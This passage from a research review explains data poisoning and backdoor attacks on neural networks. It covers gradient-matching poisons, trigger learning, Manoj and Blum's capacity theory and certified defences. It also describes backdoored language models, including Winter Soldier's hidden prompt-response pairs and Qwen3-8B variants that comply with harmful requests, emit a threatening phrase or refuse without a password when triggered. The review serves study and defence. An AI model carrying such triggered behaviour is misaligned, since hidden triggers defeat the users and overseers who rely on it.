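Feature collision can work against a network trained from scratch. In the right-hand column, it succeeded about half the time when the network was shallow and the pixel limit was generous. Perhaps shallow networks trained separately end up with more similar features than deep ones do, though Geiping and colleagues didn't test this.

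Gradient matching is weaker under stricter conditions. With a pixel limit of 8, it succeeded in 45% of 100 trials on ResNet-18, but in only 8% when the attacker prepared the poisons on ResNet-18 and the victim trained a different design, VGG11. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) also reports 45% after 200 passes through the data, but 25% after 40, so a short training run can understate the threat. In a much larger set of tests from 2026, Xu and colleagues report an average success rate of 79% for attacks on 100 airplanes, with wide differences between targets.

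Data augmentation, the random shifting and flipping in step 2, weakens the attack unless the attacker accounts for it. In one test, every attack succeeded when neither side used augmentation. The success rate fell to 32.5% when only the victim used it, and rose to 91% when the attacker's algorithm included it too. The poisons therefore don't depend on an exact arrangement of pixels.

The attack also worked on the full ImageNet dataset, which has over a million training images. The attacker altered 0.05% of them by at most 8 brightness levels, and 80% of attacks on a ResNet-18 trained from scratch succeeded. Preparing the poisons took less than four hours on a graphics processor and required no training, because the attacker could download a trained network. But that 0.05% was about half the images in the base class, because the poisons all came from that class and, as *MetaPoison* points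 out, one of 1,000 equal classes makes up only 0.1% of the data.

Differentially private training clips gradients and adds noise to limit the effect of individual examples. On CIFAR-10, it brought the attack's success rate below 15% only when it also lowered accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

### Has the network memorized the target?

Some of this evidence fits the exception view well. The method imitates the effect of memorizing a mislabelled cat. If the attacker uses one poison and removes the limit on pixel changes, the best possible poison is the target itself. Geiping and colleagues cite earlier work in which an algorithm recovered an image from the direction of its gradient alone. The pixel limit forces the attacker to use many dog images instead. Geiping and colleagues also describe targeted poisoning as implementing "a backdoor that is only triggered for a specific image".

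The attack's coverage appears to be just as narrow. Accuracy on other test images fell by about 0.1 percentage points. When Geiping and colleagues used the same 500 poisons to attack several otherwise unrelated images from one class at once, the success rate per target fell from 90% for one target to 65% for two and 36% for four. If the network had learned something general about that class from the poisons, attacking several of its members together should have been easier, but each target needed its own share of the poisons.

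Gradient-matching poisons look much less like exceptions than feature-collision poisons do. In feature collision, a poison labelled "dog" sits among the cats in feature space. Geiping and colleagues found that gradient-matching poisons were distributed in the victim's feature space like clean images of the base class. With 2,000 poisons in the data, a filter that removed the 500 strangest images caught 248 poisons on average, compared with the 200 that random removal from the same class would have caught. In tests by Yang and colleagues, Peri and colleagues' nearest-neighbour filter lowered the success rate of gradient matching only from 25% to 21%.

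The feature-space measurement used the victim's network after it had trained on the poisons, so a poison that looks ordinary there might have looked strange before training, as the single poisoned frog did.

The feature plots in *MetaPoison* are harder to interpret. In the retrained network, where the poisons worked without a collision, they didn't lie in the target's class. But in a successful attack with 50 poisons on a network trained from scratch, the poisons lay among the target's class in the early layers. The poisons and the target moved to the base class only in the last convolutional layer, and the poisons still leaned towards the target's side there. *MetaPoison* suggests that the poisons had taken on so many of the target's features that the network could no longer separate them from it. This resembles the explanation for feature collision with an overlay, although no part of the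 algorithm is designed to make the features similar. The plots show one attack, projected onto two dimensions, so it is hard to tell how common the pattern is.

Other attacks in the same paper can't work simply by placing a poison with the attacker's label next to the target. One altered only correctly labelled birds, yet made the network misclassify another bird in all 20 training runs. A correctly labelled neighbour should have made the target more likely to be classified as a bird. Another attack spread the poisons evenly over all ten classes, so about nine in ten carried a label other than the attacker's, and still produced the attacker's label 40% to 50% of the time. Both attacks needed to poison 10% of the training data, far more than the others. But they show that training can change how the network labels the target by moving the weights in a suitable direction, without any example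 that has the attacker's label and the target's features.

### Storing an exception in many examples

These results suggest that many examples can together make a network store an exception. Each example moves the weights slightly, and the combined movement changes the answer on one input, even though no example contains that input or its wrong label. If clean networks almost never give the target the attacker's label, a 90% success rate means that the 500 poisons have a joint influence of about 0.9, though any one of them may have almost none. For example, if 40 poison gradients at right angles to one another add up to the target's direction, removing one lowers the cosine only from 1 to 0.99.

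Experiments that remove poisons support this. Geiping and colleagues deleted a random half of the victim's ImageNet training data, poisons included, and the attack still succeeded in all five runs. With 70% deleted, it succeeded in 60% of runs. In *MetaPoison*, a random 500 poisons from a set of 5,000 worked better than 500 that the algorithm designed as a complete set. The poisons evidently do not depend on the rest of their set to work.

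But the poisons don't all contribute equally. Yang and colleagues searched 500 gradient-matching poisons for the smallest group that made the attack succeed. About 40 images (8%) were enough, and the rest failed without them. They argue that most images can't be altered, within the pixel limit, to match such a complicated gradient. As training went on, the gradients of the effective poisons became more similar to the target's but very different from each other, much as in the two-weight example.

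This makes the effective poisons unusual after all, but they are harder to identify by their loss than a mislabelled cat, which has a high loss until the network memorizes it. Removing the images with the highest loss was a poor way to find the effective poisons, because it removed a larger number of clean images. Removing images whose gradients were unlike those of the rest of their class worked much better, and lowered the attack's success rate from 45% to 1%. It also lowered test accuracy from 95% to 90%, so many harmless images must also have had unusual gradients.

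These experiments don't prove that the stored exception can be arbitrary, because a photograph of a cat already has something in common with photographs of dogs, and the poisons might exploit that. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) removed this possibility in *Data Taggants*. They wanted to let the owner of a dataset detect whether somebody had trained on it. They generated images of random noise, gave each a random label from ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and used gradient matching to alter 0.1% of the dataset so that a network would learn these labels. The noise images were never in the training data.

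For 87.5% of the noise images, the chosen label was among the trained network's ten most likely answers, compared with 1% expected by chance. It was the single most likely answer for only 10%. Inserting copies of the noise images directly raised those figures to 100% and 85%. The network had therefore learned arbitrary associations from examples that did not contain them, but much more weakly than by direct memorization. With simpler data augmentation, the chosen label was the most likely answer for 57.5% of the noise images, so the weakness depends partly on how the victim trains the network.

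This experiment also helps with the problem with the feature-space measurement. Bouaziz and colleagues ran a nearest-neighbour search for outliers on the features of a network trained only on clean data, and it found at most about 1% of their altered images. The images apparently looked ordinary before any network had trained on them, which suggests that their own memorization scores would be low, though nobody computed these.

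The same method works on text. In a language model, the counterpart of a mislabelled image is a prompt with a particular continuation. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) chose a secret prompt of 256 random tokens (words or pieces of words) and a short random response. They searched for other token sequences whose training gradient pointed in the same direction as the secret pair's. These sequences made up less than 0.005% of the training text, which contained neither the prompt nor the response verbatim.

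They trained models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and checked how highly each model ranked the secret response. For the largest model, the probability of ranking it so highly by chance was below 10⁻⁵⁵. Inserting the secret directly was the most effective method. A simpler attack, which paired single tokens of the prompt with single tokens of the response, did far worse than gradient matching, so the model had learned more than a link between individual tokens. The poisons were gibberish, so filters for text quality easily caught them. In the examples Bouaziz and colleagues give, the model produced the secret response after the secret prompt but not after other prompts made of random tokens, so it had not learned to answer all gibberish that way.

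## The case that a trigger is learned as a rule

A trigger is much easier for a network to learn than the single exception that a gradient-matching attacker has to spread over hundreds of images. Suppose 500 photographs of all kinds carry a white square and the label "dog". The network could memorize 500 unrelated exceptions, but a single detector for the square would fit them all. Networks develop detectors for muzzles and fur because these help to predict the labels, and the training algorithm treats a square that predicts "dog" the same way as a muzzle that does.

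Success rates already support much of this view, because they are measured on new stamped images, which serve as a kind of held-out test. Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign network, for example, could hardly have misread so many new stop signs by memorizing its training images individually. But a high success rate is little evidence of how the rule forms or how much it depends on the trigger's exact appearance.

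### The trigger as one more predictive feature

Khaddaj and colleagues turn the comparison with ordinary features into something measurable. The support of a feature, such as "contains a red square", is the set of training examples that have it. The held-out test then leaves one of these examples out of training and varies the number k of the others that stay in. This gives the feature's output function:

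g(k) = average margin on a left-out example with the feature, over training sets that contain exactly k examples with the feature

The margin is the network's score for the example's label minus its highest score for any other class. For a stamped image the label is the attacker's, so a positive margin means that the backdoor works on that image. The strength of the feature is what one more example adds:

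s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A flat g would suggest that the model memorized the poisoned examples as separate exceptions, and a rising g would suggest that it learned a rule. Natural features should also make g rise, some faster than others. For example, adding a photograph of a rare dog breed quickly improves accuracy on that breed, while adding another photograph with grass in it changes very little.

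Khaddaj and colleagues put a small red square on 500 random CIFAR-10 training images (1% of the set) and gave them all the same label. They then trained 100,000 networks, each on a random half of the data. For each stamped image, they took the networks that had not trained on it, grouped them by how many other stamped images they had trained on, and averaged the margin within each group. The margin rose steadily with the number of stamped images, but barely changed when they measured it on clean images. The networks therefore learned something from some stamped images that carried over to others they had not trained on.

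A random half of the data contains about 250 of the 500 stamped images, and rarely fewer than 215 or more than 285. The experiment therefore measures the slope of g only around 250. It doesn't show how g changes as the number of stamped images rises from zero, where the network first learns the trigger.

g can be flat even when the network has learned the trigger. In another test, 5% of the images carried a trigger, and the slope was about zero across random halves of the data. Yet the trigger worked on 96% of test images when the network trained on the full dataset. The slope reappeared when Khaddaj and colleagues trained on random subsets of 30% instead of 50%. The likely explanation is saturation, meaning that with over a thousand stamped images already in the training set, adding another made no difference.

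They also built a defence on the assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They search for the group of training images that most raise one another's margins, remove the images that appear most often in such groups, and retrain. In eight attacks, the trigger worked on 16% to 99% of test images before the defence was applied and on less than 4% afterwards. The search uses no information about what the images look like, so its success is further evidence that stamped images act as a group.

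A trigger resembles a natural feature even more closely when all the training labels are correct. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet photographs of cats and left the correct labels unchanged. Networks trained on these photographs leaned towards "cat" when a hat appeared on something else. A network that learns from this dataset that hats go with cats has done what training is supposed to make it do.

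Some triggers exist without an attacker planting them. Networks trained on ordinary ImageNet data can classify a photograph of something else as a tennis ball when someone pastes a small tennis ball onto it. Earlier researchers found that adding antlers to CIFAR-10 images makes networks more likely to classify them as deer. The antlers are the stronger example, because a frog with antlers isn't a deer, while the altered photograph does contain a tennis ball. Anyone who knows that networks associate antlers with deer can exploit this without changing the training data.

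From these cases, Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that no method can tell a trigger from a natural feature without making assumptions about the data or the attack. They support this claim with examples but don't prove it. The claim is about detection in general, so a particular trigger may still be easy to find. For example, anyone who looked through the stamped images would notice that pictures of ten different things all had a red square and the same label.

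### When the image already explains the label

If a trigger is one predictive feature among many, a network should tend to ignore it when the others already predict the label. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) tested this in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* by restricting the BadNets method to images that really belonged to the attacker's target class. To make a network associate a stamp with "bird", for instance, they stamped only images of birds.

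The attack mostly failed when the stamped images kept their correct labels. Even with the stamp on 1,250 images, a quarter of the target class, the success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. With wrong labels, about 75 stamped images were enough for a very successful attack. A network can classify a correctly labeled bird by its beak and feathers, so the stamp does little to reduce the training loss. Examples that a network already classifies well also have small gradients, so they hardly change its weights.

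Turner and colleagues then made the birds harder to recognize before stamping them. Their more effective method used adversarial perturbations, small pixel changes optimized to make a network err. They computed these changes on a separately trained network and kept them small enough that every image they inspected still matched its label. With 75 such images, the attack succeeded more than half the time for half of the classes. Without the perturbations, stamping fewer than 300 images had no useful effect. Khaddaj and colleagues report a similar difference with more poisoned images. When 5% of the training images carried a trigger and a correct label, the trigger worked on 59% of test images if those training images had been perturbed and on 26% if they had not.

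Turner and colleagues have evidence against one possible objection, that the network simply memorizes hard images. They stamped 300 perturbed images of cars and followed the network's loss on them during training, with and without the stamp. The loss on the stamped images was about as low as on clean images, and often lower, but the loss on the same images without the stamp stayed high until the end. A network that had memorized the individual cars would probably have recognized them without the stamp too, since nothing else in the picture had changed, but this network relied heavily on the stamp.

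Another experiment shows that the network also has to learn how much weight to give the stamp. Turner and colleagues added random noise to the images instead of adversarial perturbations. A little noise made the attack stronger, but a lot made it fail. Their explanation is that a very noisy image contains almost nothing except the stamp, so the network can fit it with a weak link between stamp and label. That link is too weak to override the features of a recognizable frog in a clear test photograph. Adversarial perturbations add features of a wrong class, so the network must learn a link strong enough to override them.

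The link between trigger and label can also become too strong. When Turner and colleagues stamped every image in a class, the network misclassified that whole class whenever the stamp was missing, because it relied on the stamp instead of the class's real features.

The learned rule extends to stamps that differ from those in the training data. In one version of the attack, the training images carried a faint stamp that changed pixels by only 16 brightness levels out of 255. Turner and colleagues then tested the network with the same stamp at full contrast. Wherever the faint stamp had worked more than 20% of the time, the full-contrast stamp worked almost every time. A detector whose output grows with the pattern's contrast would produce this result, whereas there is no obvious reason to expect it from a store of particular training images.

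But the network can only learn from what is left of the stamp after data augmentation. Random cropping can cut off the corner that holds the stamp, and flipping can move it to the other side. With this augmentation, a stamp in one corner was essentially useless. Stamps in all four corners survived, and the attack then worked better than it did without augmentation. Turner and colleagues suspect that augmentation makes the ordinary task harder, so the network relies more on the stamp, which is easier to learn.

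### How poison switches on a detector

None of these experiments explains why a network would build a detector for a pattern that appears in so few images. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) studies a model simple enough to solve exactly. Its cats and dogs are two clouds of points instead of photographs. The clouds have the same bell-curve shape, and their centres are on opposite sides of the origin. The attacker takes a fraction π of the cats, moves each one a distance α in a fixed direction, and labels it "dog". The direction is the trigger, and α is its strength, like the visibility of the stamp in a photograph.

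The classifier computes

f(x) = w · x + (β/2)(u · x)² + c

and answers "cat" if the result is positive and "dog" if it is negative. The first term, together with the constant c, is an ordinary linear classifier. The middle term measures how far x lies along a direction u, squares that distance and gives it a weight of β/2. Seddik and Seddik call the whole thing a quadratic neuron. Training chooses w, β and c to bring f(x) as close as possible, in mean squared error, to +1 for cats and −1 for dogs.

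Training on clean data makes β exactly zero. The two clouds mirror each other, so (u · x)² has the same distribution in both and can't help separate them. If u points along the trigger, the poisoned cats have large values of (u · x)² and most other points have small ones. Training on the poisoned data then makes β negative, which pushes the poisoned cats towards "dog" and leaves nearly all other points where they were. The classifier now has a trigger detector that the clean classifier did not have. If u is at right angles to the trigger, β stays at zero however much poison the attacker adds.

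This classifier can't memorize individual examples. It applies the same few weights to every point, and the theory assumes unlimited training data, so leaving out any one poison makes no difference. Every poison therefore has a memorization score of zero, yet the backdoor still works. This shows that a backdoor can exist without any memorization in Feldman's sense, though we can't infer from this model whether real networks also memorize their stamped images.

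The learned rule differs slightly from the one the attacker taught. The detector squares its input, so it would also respond to a strong inverted trigger, such as a dark patch where the training images had a bright one.

Seddik and Seddik use the model to work out how strong a trigger must be when poisons are scarce. They compare the quadratic neuron with a classifier whose features are frozen, which in this model means a linear classifier without the squared term. The results below hold when π is small and the trigger is unrelated to the difference between cats and dogs.

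With frozen features, the poison can only tilt the boundary. The poisoned cats are a fraction π of all cats and lie a distance α along the trigger direction, so the tilt is proportional to πα. A triggered test image lies the same distance α in that direction, so the tilt changes its score by an amount proportional to πα × α = πα².

With learned features, β depends on how strongly the squared feature is associated with the label "dog". This feature is about α² for each poisoned cat, so β grows in proportion to πα². It is also about α² for a triggered test image, so the image's score changes in proportion to πα² × α² = πα⁴.

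An attacker who wants the same success rate with fewer poisons has to keep these products constant. That gives two budget laws:

- frozen features: α is proportional to π^(−1/2)
- learned features: α is proportional to π^(−1/4)

If the attacker uses 10,000 times fewer poisons, the trigger must be 100 times stronger (the square root of 10,000) when the classifier's features are frozen, but only 10 times stronger (the fourth root) when they are learned. Suppose a stamp that changes pixels by 2 brightness levels is enough when the attacker poisons 10% of the cats. At 0.001%, the stamp would have to change pixels by 200 levels, most of the range from black to white, if the features are frozen, but by only 20 levels if they are learned.

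Accuracy on clean data barely reveals the attack, because it changes only in proportion to π². Feature learning also doesn't raise the attacker's maximum success rate. When poisons are rare and the clouds overlap so much that a clean classifier is 93% accurate, even an unlimited trigger works on only about 98.5% of cats, with or without feature learning.

To test the laws, Seddik and Seddik used three pairs of image classes: handwritten 3s and 8s, pullovers and coats, and ships and birds. They trained on artificial points rather than the images, drawing 10,000 points from Gaussian distributions with the same pixel means and covariances as the images in each pair. The required trigger strength followed the predicted exponents closely. With 1% poison and a trigger strength of 1, the quadratic neuron assigned the attacker's label to 97% of triggered points for the digits, compared with 15% for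 the linear classifier. For ships and birds the figures were 53% and 33%, though neither classifier got much more than 70% of the clean points right.

These tests are better evidence that the mathematics is correct than that it describes real networks. The data points followed the bell curve that the theory assumes, and the poison fraction ranged only from 1% to 36%, so the 10,000-fold example above extrapolates far beyond the tests. Seddik and Seddik also ran a more relevant comparison, using an ordinary neural network. They trained it once with its features nearly fixed and once with features that could adapt. At every poison fraction they tried, a weaker trigger was enough when the features could adapt.

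The theory also simplifies by assuming that u points straight at the trigger. When Seddik and Seddik trained u instead, in one version of the model, its alignment with the trigger was 0.95 for a moderate trigger and 0.64 for a very strong one, where 1 is perfect. That is probably good enough, because by their calculation the detector matters more than the tilt once the alignment exceeds about π^(1/4), which is 0.1 when the attacker has poisoned one cat in 10,000.

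The paper's formula implies that a trigger is easiest to plant along a direction in which the clean data hardly vary, although the paper remarks that more variation makes it easier. The bright corner pixel in Gu and colleagues' digit experiments is a good example of such a trigger, since the corners of images of handwritten digits are almost always dark.

Seddik and Seddik suggest that the law for learned features explains why the number of poisoned examples needed to backdoor a language model hardly grows with the size of its training data. The law can only be part of the explanation, because under it the trigger must still be stronger whenever the poisoned fraction falls.

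### Different patterns, one internal direction

If a network has a trigger detector, the detector's output should be visible in feature space. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) looked for it by averaging a network's features over many clean images, then over the same images with the trigger, and taking the difference between the two averages. They call this difference, scaled to length 1, the backdoor direction.

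They then took 100 CIFAR-10 images and, without changing any pixels, moved their features along this direction in a network that had learned a white-square trigger. The average probability of the attacker's label rose from about 7% to about 90% when the features had moved 60% as far as the real trigger would have moved them, and to nearly 100% at the full distance. A single average shift thus worked on images with very different contents, as one would expect if the network represents the trigger separately from the rest of the picture.

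Abad and colleagues argue that patterns other than the original trigger can produce the same shift in a network's features. A network reduces thousands of pixel values to a few hundred features, so many different changes to the pixels must have similar effects on the features. They searched for small changes to each image that moved its features along the backdoor direction and produced the attacker's label. The search covered four kinds of backdoor: a white square, a faint cartoon cat blended over the whole picture, a slight warping, and a pattern generated separately for each image. Across three datasets and two network designs, the new patterns succeeded on 63% to 100% of images. On this account, the network has learned something closer to "if the features shift this way, answer dog" than to "if there is a white square, answer dog".

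Two published defences meant to repair the network reduced the original triggers' success on CIFAR-10 to between 8% and 21%, where chance is 10%. But when Abad and colleagues searched the repaired networks again, they still found patterns that worked on 63% to 87% of images.

But networks without a backdoor also have adversarial perturbations, and an attacker can often choose which wrong answer these produce, so the search guided by the backdoor direction may have found ordinary weaknesses of this kind. To check this, Abad and colleagues ran a standard adversarial search on the backdoored networks, aiming for the attacker's label but ignoring the backdoor direction. For one network design, they report results from both searches under the same pixel limit, for four backdoors on each of three datasets. The standard search did as well as the guided one or slightly better in all twelve comparisons.

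So the success rates don't show that the new patterns use the backdoor. Abad and colleagues rely instead on evidence of alignment. The guided search moves features further along the backdoor direction, and the standard search also tends to move them that way. But this direction may not be specific to the backdoor. It runs from clean images to images that the network classifies as the attacker's class, so it must point towards that class to some extent. Any change that leads the network to choose that class would probably align somewhat with this direction.

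Running both searches on clean networks would help settle this. Abad and colleagues used clean networks as controls, but only for the original triggers, which produced the attacker's label about as often as chance. They report no adversarial search on clean networks, so we can't tell how much the backdoor contributed to the new patterns' success. The results on repaired networks have the same gap, because ordinary adversarial perturbations would also survive a defence that removed the backdoor completely. Even the experiment that moved features directly needs this control, because moving a cat's features far enough towards those of the average dog should produce "dog" in a clean network too.

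One result suggests that the backdoor does not bring the attacker's class closer to ordinary images. When Abad and colleagues searched for changes that would produce any wrong answer, the attacker's label was among the least common results. They conclude that the backdoor region of feature space exists but is far from most clean images. Another reason for caution is that each new pattern was made for a single image, while a real trigger works on nearly any image. Abad and colleagues write that a universal alternative would be the strongest evidence for their view, but they leave the search for one to future work.

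### What backdoors in language models have in common

A backdoor in a language model can link almost any phrase to almost any behaviour. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, report that many backdoors with different triggers and behaviours overlap internally. If the model learned each link separately, these backdoors should have little in common.

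Mahmoud and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters, with backdoored versions of it. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Theirs had about 65,000 features. One backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, another made it print a fixed threatening phrase, and a third made it refuse to help unless the prompt contained a password. For each backdoor, they gave the same triggered prompts to the original and backdoored models and listed the ten features whose activity differed most. Five features appeared on at least two of the three lists, whereas lists drawn at random from 65,000 features would almost never overlap.

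They then suppressed each of the five features on prompts with the trigger and amplified each one on prompts without it. The table gives the best result from any single feature for four backdoors they had not used to find the features.

| Backdoor | Largest reduction in attack success from suppression | Highest attack success without the trigger from amplification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refuses harmless requests | 100% | 39% |
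| Gives harmful advice when the prompt names a certain country | 81% | 78% |
| Mislabels the sentiment of a text (fine-tuned) | 96% | 91% |
| Mislabels the sentiment of a text (weights edited directly) | 42% | 30% |

No single feature controlled all four backdoors. Suppressing one feature stopped the refusals completely but had no effect on the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor. The sentiment figures for amplification are also weaker evidence than they look, because there may be many easy ways to push a model into one of two labels. When Mahmoud and colleagues amplified a direction built from general questions, such as whether the model was trustworthy, the model produced the attacker's sentiment label on 100% of prompts without the trigger.

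Mahmoud and colleagues interpret the shared features as a switch between modes of behaviour rather than a trigger detector. The password backdoor fits this reading. Its trigger restores normal behaviour, and four of the five features, when amplified individually, made the model help on at least 83% of prompts that lacked the password. In a rule of the form "if the trigger is present, do this", the shared features seem to belong to the consequence rather than the condition. Each model must still have its own way of recognizing its trigger.

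The features carry some information about whether a trigger is present. A classifier trained only on the harmful-compliance backdoor, using features found with that backdoor, could partly separate triggered from clean prompts for other backdoors. Its average score for each of six models was between 0.60 and 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Mahmoud and colleagues also blocked the shared features during fine-tuning to test whether backdoors could form without them. In Qwen3-8B, this cut the harmful-compliance backdoor's success rate from 95% to 3% and the fixed-phrase backdoor's from 100% to 0%. Refusal backdoors were harder to prevent, perhaps because they rely on the same circuits a model uses to refuse dangerous requests.

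All three backdoors that yielded the shared features came from the same fine-tuning method, and Mahmoud and colleagues do not report which features change when that method is used to teach a model something harmless, such as answering in rhyme. The five features might change whenever a model learns a new habit of this kind. Blocking them left the other models' scores on a general-knowledge test about the same, but that test measures what a model already knows, not whether it can still learn a harmless habit.

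Mahmoud and colleagues also found limits to the overlap. The overlap was weaker for the backdoor made by editing weights directly, as the table shows. It disappeared for a model that had learned to associate the year 2027 with Israel and carried the association over to unrelated questions. The five shared features were not strongly active in that model, and changing them did not reliably affect the bias. Only two features consistently controlled the bias, and both were specific to Hebrew text and content about Israel.

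## The case that both attacks are memorization in spare capacity

A network can learn a trigger or an exception only if it has more capacity than its ordinary task needs. On the view that both attacks are memorization, an attacker who makes a white square mean "dog" and one who makes the network call the grey cat a dog do much the same thing, because both fill this spare capacity with something unrelated to telling cats from dogs. Manoj and Blum developed this idea into a theory of backdoors, and part of it also applies to single inputs.

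### Two classifiers in one

Their setting has two classes, and the learner picks a classifier from a fixed set called the hypothesis class, such as all the straight lines on a plane. One classifier in this set, h\*, labels every ordinary input correctly. The learner picks the classifier that makes the fewest errors on the training data, and if several tie, it may pick any of them.

The attacker picks some cats at random, adds the trigger to each, labels them "dog" and puts them in the training data. A trigger can be any change that doesn't change the correct label. The attack succeeds if, with high probability, the learner's classifier labels nearly all new triggered cats "dog", however much clean data the learner has. Manoj and Blum describe the outcome as "learning two classifiers in one", where the learner's classifier matches the true classifier on ordinary inputs and the attacker's on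 triggered ones.

Memorization capacity measures how much room a class has for this. Take k separate sets of inputs, X₁ to Xₖ. The class can memorize them on top of h\* if, for every way of assigning "cat" or "dog" to each set, it contains a classifier that

- gives every input in each set the label assigned to that set, and
- agrees with h\* on ordinary data with probability 1.

The memorization capacity is the largest k for which such sets exist. The class must be able to give each set either label without making mistakes on ordinary data, so an ordinary input must have zero probability of falling in any of the sets. Manoj and Blum call these sets irrelevant.

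In a backdoor attack, the set to memorize consists of all cats with the trigger added. For sets of this kind, Manoj and Blum prove that:

- if the capacity is at least 1, some trigger gives the attacker a successful backdoor;
- if the capacity is 0, no backdoor meets their conditions for success;
- if the capacity is at least k, the attacker can plant k backdoors at once, each with its own trigger and label.

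They also bound the number of poisons. If the attack may fail on a share ε of triggered inputs, and may fail altogether with probability δ, then a number of the order of

(V + log(1/δ)) / ε

is enough. V is the class's VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. The amount of clean data does not appear in the formula, so the poisoned share of the training set can shrink towards zero as the clean data grow.

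Under the definition, a memorized set can be as small as a single point. In one of Manoj and Blum's examples, inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each classifier in the class may switch between "cat" and "dog" at most d times along the line. If the true labelling switches s times, the capacity is at least (d − s)/2, rounded down, because a classifier can use two spare switches to give a single point the opposite label. If the true labelling switches once and the limit is five, a classifier has room for two such exceptions.

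This is the best argument for treating the two attacks alike. Under Manoj and Blum's definition, a trigger can even replace every cat photograph with the same photograph of the grey cat. The "backdoor" is then the crudest form of targeted poisoning, in which the attacker adds mislabelled copies of the target. But the theorems assume that the poisons are mislabelled and come from the region the attacker wants to change, so they do not cover gradient matching, which uses correctly labelled photographs of dogs that need not resemble the target.

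### An empty direction, and a problem without one

Linear classifiers show where spare capacity comes from. Suppose each photograph has only two pixels. The first is between 1 and 5 for dogs and between −5 and −1 for cats, and the second, in the corner, is always 0. A classifier that answers "dog" when

x₁ > 0

is always right. The attacker's trigger sets the corner pixel to 1. A classifier that answers "dog" when

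x₁ + 10x₂ > 0

gives the same answer as before on every clean photograph, because x₂ is 0 there. On triggered cats, the sum is between 5 and 9, so it calls all of them dogs. The corner pixel is a direction that the clean data leave empty, and the learner can give it any weight without changing a single clean prediction.

Manoj and Blum show that if the inputs have d dimensions and the clean data occupy only s of them, the capacity is at least d − s. If images of 784 pixels varied in only 600 independent directions, an attacker could plant 184 different backdoors in the same linear classifier.

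The attacker doesn't always need to know which directions are empty. Manoj and Blum prove that a random direction works with high probability when d is at least of the order of s log(s/δ)/γ², where γ is the distance between the clean data and the decision boundary. With that many dimensions, a random direction lies almost entirely outside the part of the space that the data occupy.

The two-pixel example also shows why the theorem requires many poisons. Suppose the only poison is a triggered cat at (−1, 1). The learner could fit it with a weight of 1.5 on the corner pixel, but a triggered cat at (−5, 1) would then score −3.5 and still be classified as a cat. Since the learner may pick any classifier that fits, the attacker needs enough random poisons to rule out nearly all classifiers on which the trigger often fails.

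Manoj and Blum also describe a problem that is immune to backdoors. In a simple case, the clean data fill a disc, and the class contains every straight boundary through the disc's centre. To relabel any triggered input inside the disc, the boundary has to turn, which misclassifies a wedge of ordinary inputs. They prove that the capacity is zero whenever the data fill a convex body (a solid shape without dents or holes), leaving aside points exactly on the true boundary.

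Their proof that zero capacity rules out a backdoor assumes the attacker needs arbitrarily high accuracy on clean data. If ordinary inputs fall in the triggered region 0.1% of the time, a backdoor there lowers accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, which few developers would notice. Zero capacity therefore rules out a backdoor that leaves clean accuracy intact, but a real attacker can usually accept a small loss.

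### Two senses of "memorize"

To memorize a set in Manoj and Blum's sense is to fit a region of inputs that is irrelevant to the ordinary task. Feldman's score instead depends on what happens when a single example is left out of training. Manoj and Blum point out that their notion differs from the memorization of rare examples that Feldman and Zhang studied, because it concerns capacity on top of the task. The two can come apart in either direction:

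| Training example | Region irrelevant to the ordinary task? | High score when left out? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary dog | No | No |
| The only example of a rare breed | No | Yes |
| One of 500 cats with the trigger, labelled "dog" | Yes | No |
| A single mislabelled cat, cut out by two spare switches | Yes | Yes |

The third row follows almost directly from their theorem. Each poison is a random triggered cat, so a poison left out of training is like any other new triggered cat. Suppose the attack still works with one poison fewer, and in at least 99% of training runs the classifier gives at least 95% of new triggered cats the attacker's label. The left-out poison then gets that label at least 94% of the time. Training on it can raise this to 100% at most, so the average memorization score is at most 0.06.

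A backdoor can therefore be both memorized, in the sense that it uses spare capacity, and a learned rule, in the sense that it generalizes to held-out triggered inputs. Manoj and Blum's definition of a successful attack requires this generalization, since they measure success on new triggered inputs.

### The theory of attacks on one input

A separate branch of learning theory studies attackers who target a single test input. *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) assumes that the attacker knows the target and can replace up to b of the m training examples with anything. The learner knows neither the target nor which examples the attacker replaced. The paper measures harm as the share of test inputs on which some attack within this limit would cause an error. The attack can be different for each input, so this share can be large even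 if every attack changes only one answer.

Their main positive result is that if b grows more slowly than m, for example as √m, then any class that is learnable without an attacker is still learnable with one. The simplest version of the proof has the learner train on a random sample of √(m/b) examples and throw the rest away. With a million examples and 100 poisons, that is a sample of 100, and the chance that it contains any poison is at most

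100 × 100 / 1,000,000 = 1%

This works only if the attacker can't predict the sample. Gao and colleagues defend against an attacker who can by splitting the data into blocks, training a classifier on each and taking a majority vote. Each poisoned example affects only one block, and so at most one vote. If 700 classifiers vote "cat" and 300 vote "dog", the attacker has to change at least 200 examples to stop "cat" from winning. The vote count therefore certifies how much poisoning the prediction can withstand.

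The protection holds only when poison is very rare. If the task takes 1,000 examples to learn without an attacker, the sampling method requires m/b to be at least 1,000², which allows one poison per million examples. A more complex class takes more examples to learn, and the required ratio grows with the square of that number. This limit applies to one method, so a better one might tolerate more poison.

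If the attacker instead controls a constant fraction of the data, Gao and colleagues prove that for some classes no learner is safe. For flat boundaries through the origin, the attacker can push the expected error towards 100%. When the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, a learner that has to output a flat boundary can succeed only if the number of poisons is small compared with m/√d. Most points on a high-dimensional sphere lie very close to any given flat surface through its centre, so a slight rotation of the boundary is enough to put a chosen point on the other side. This resembles the dog-and-fish experiment, in which the boundary rotated but the classification of hardly any other photographs changed.

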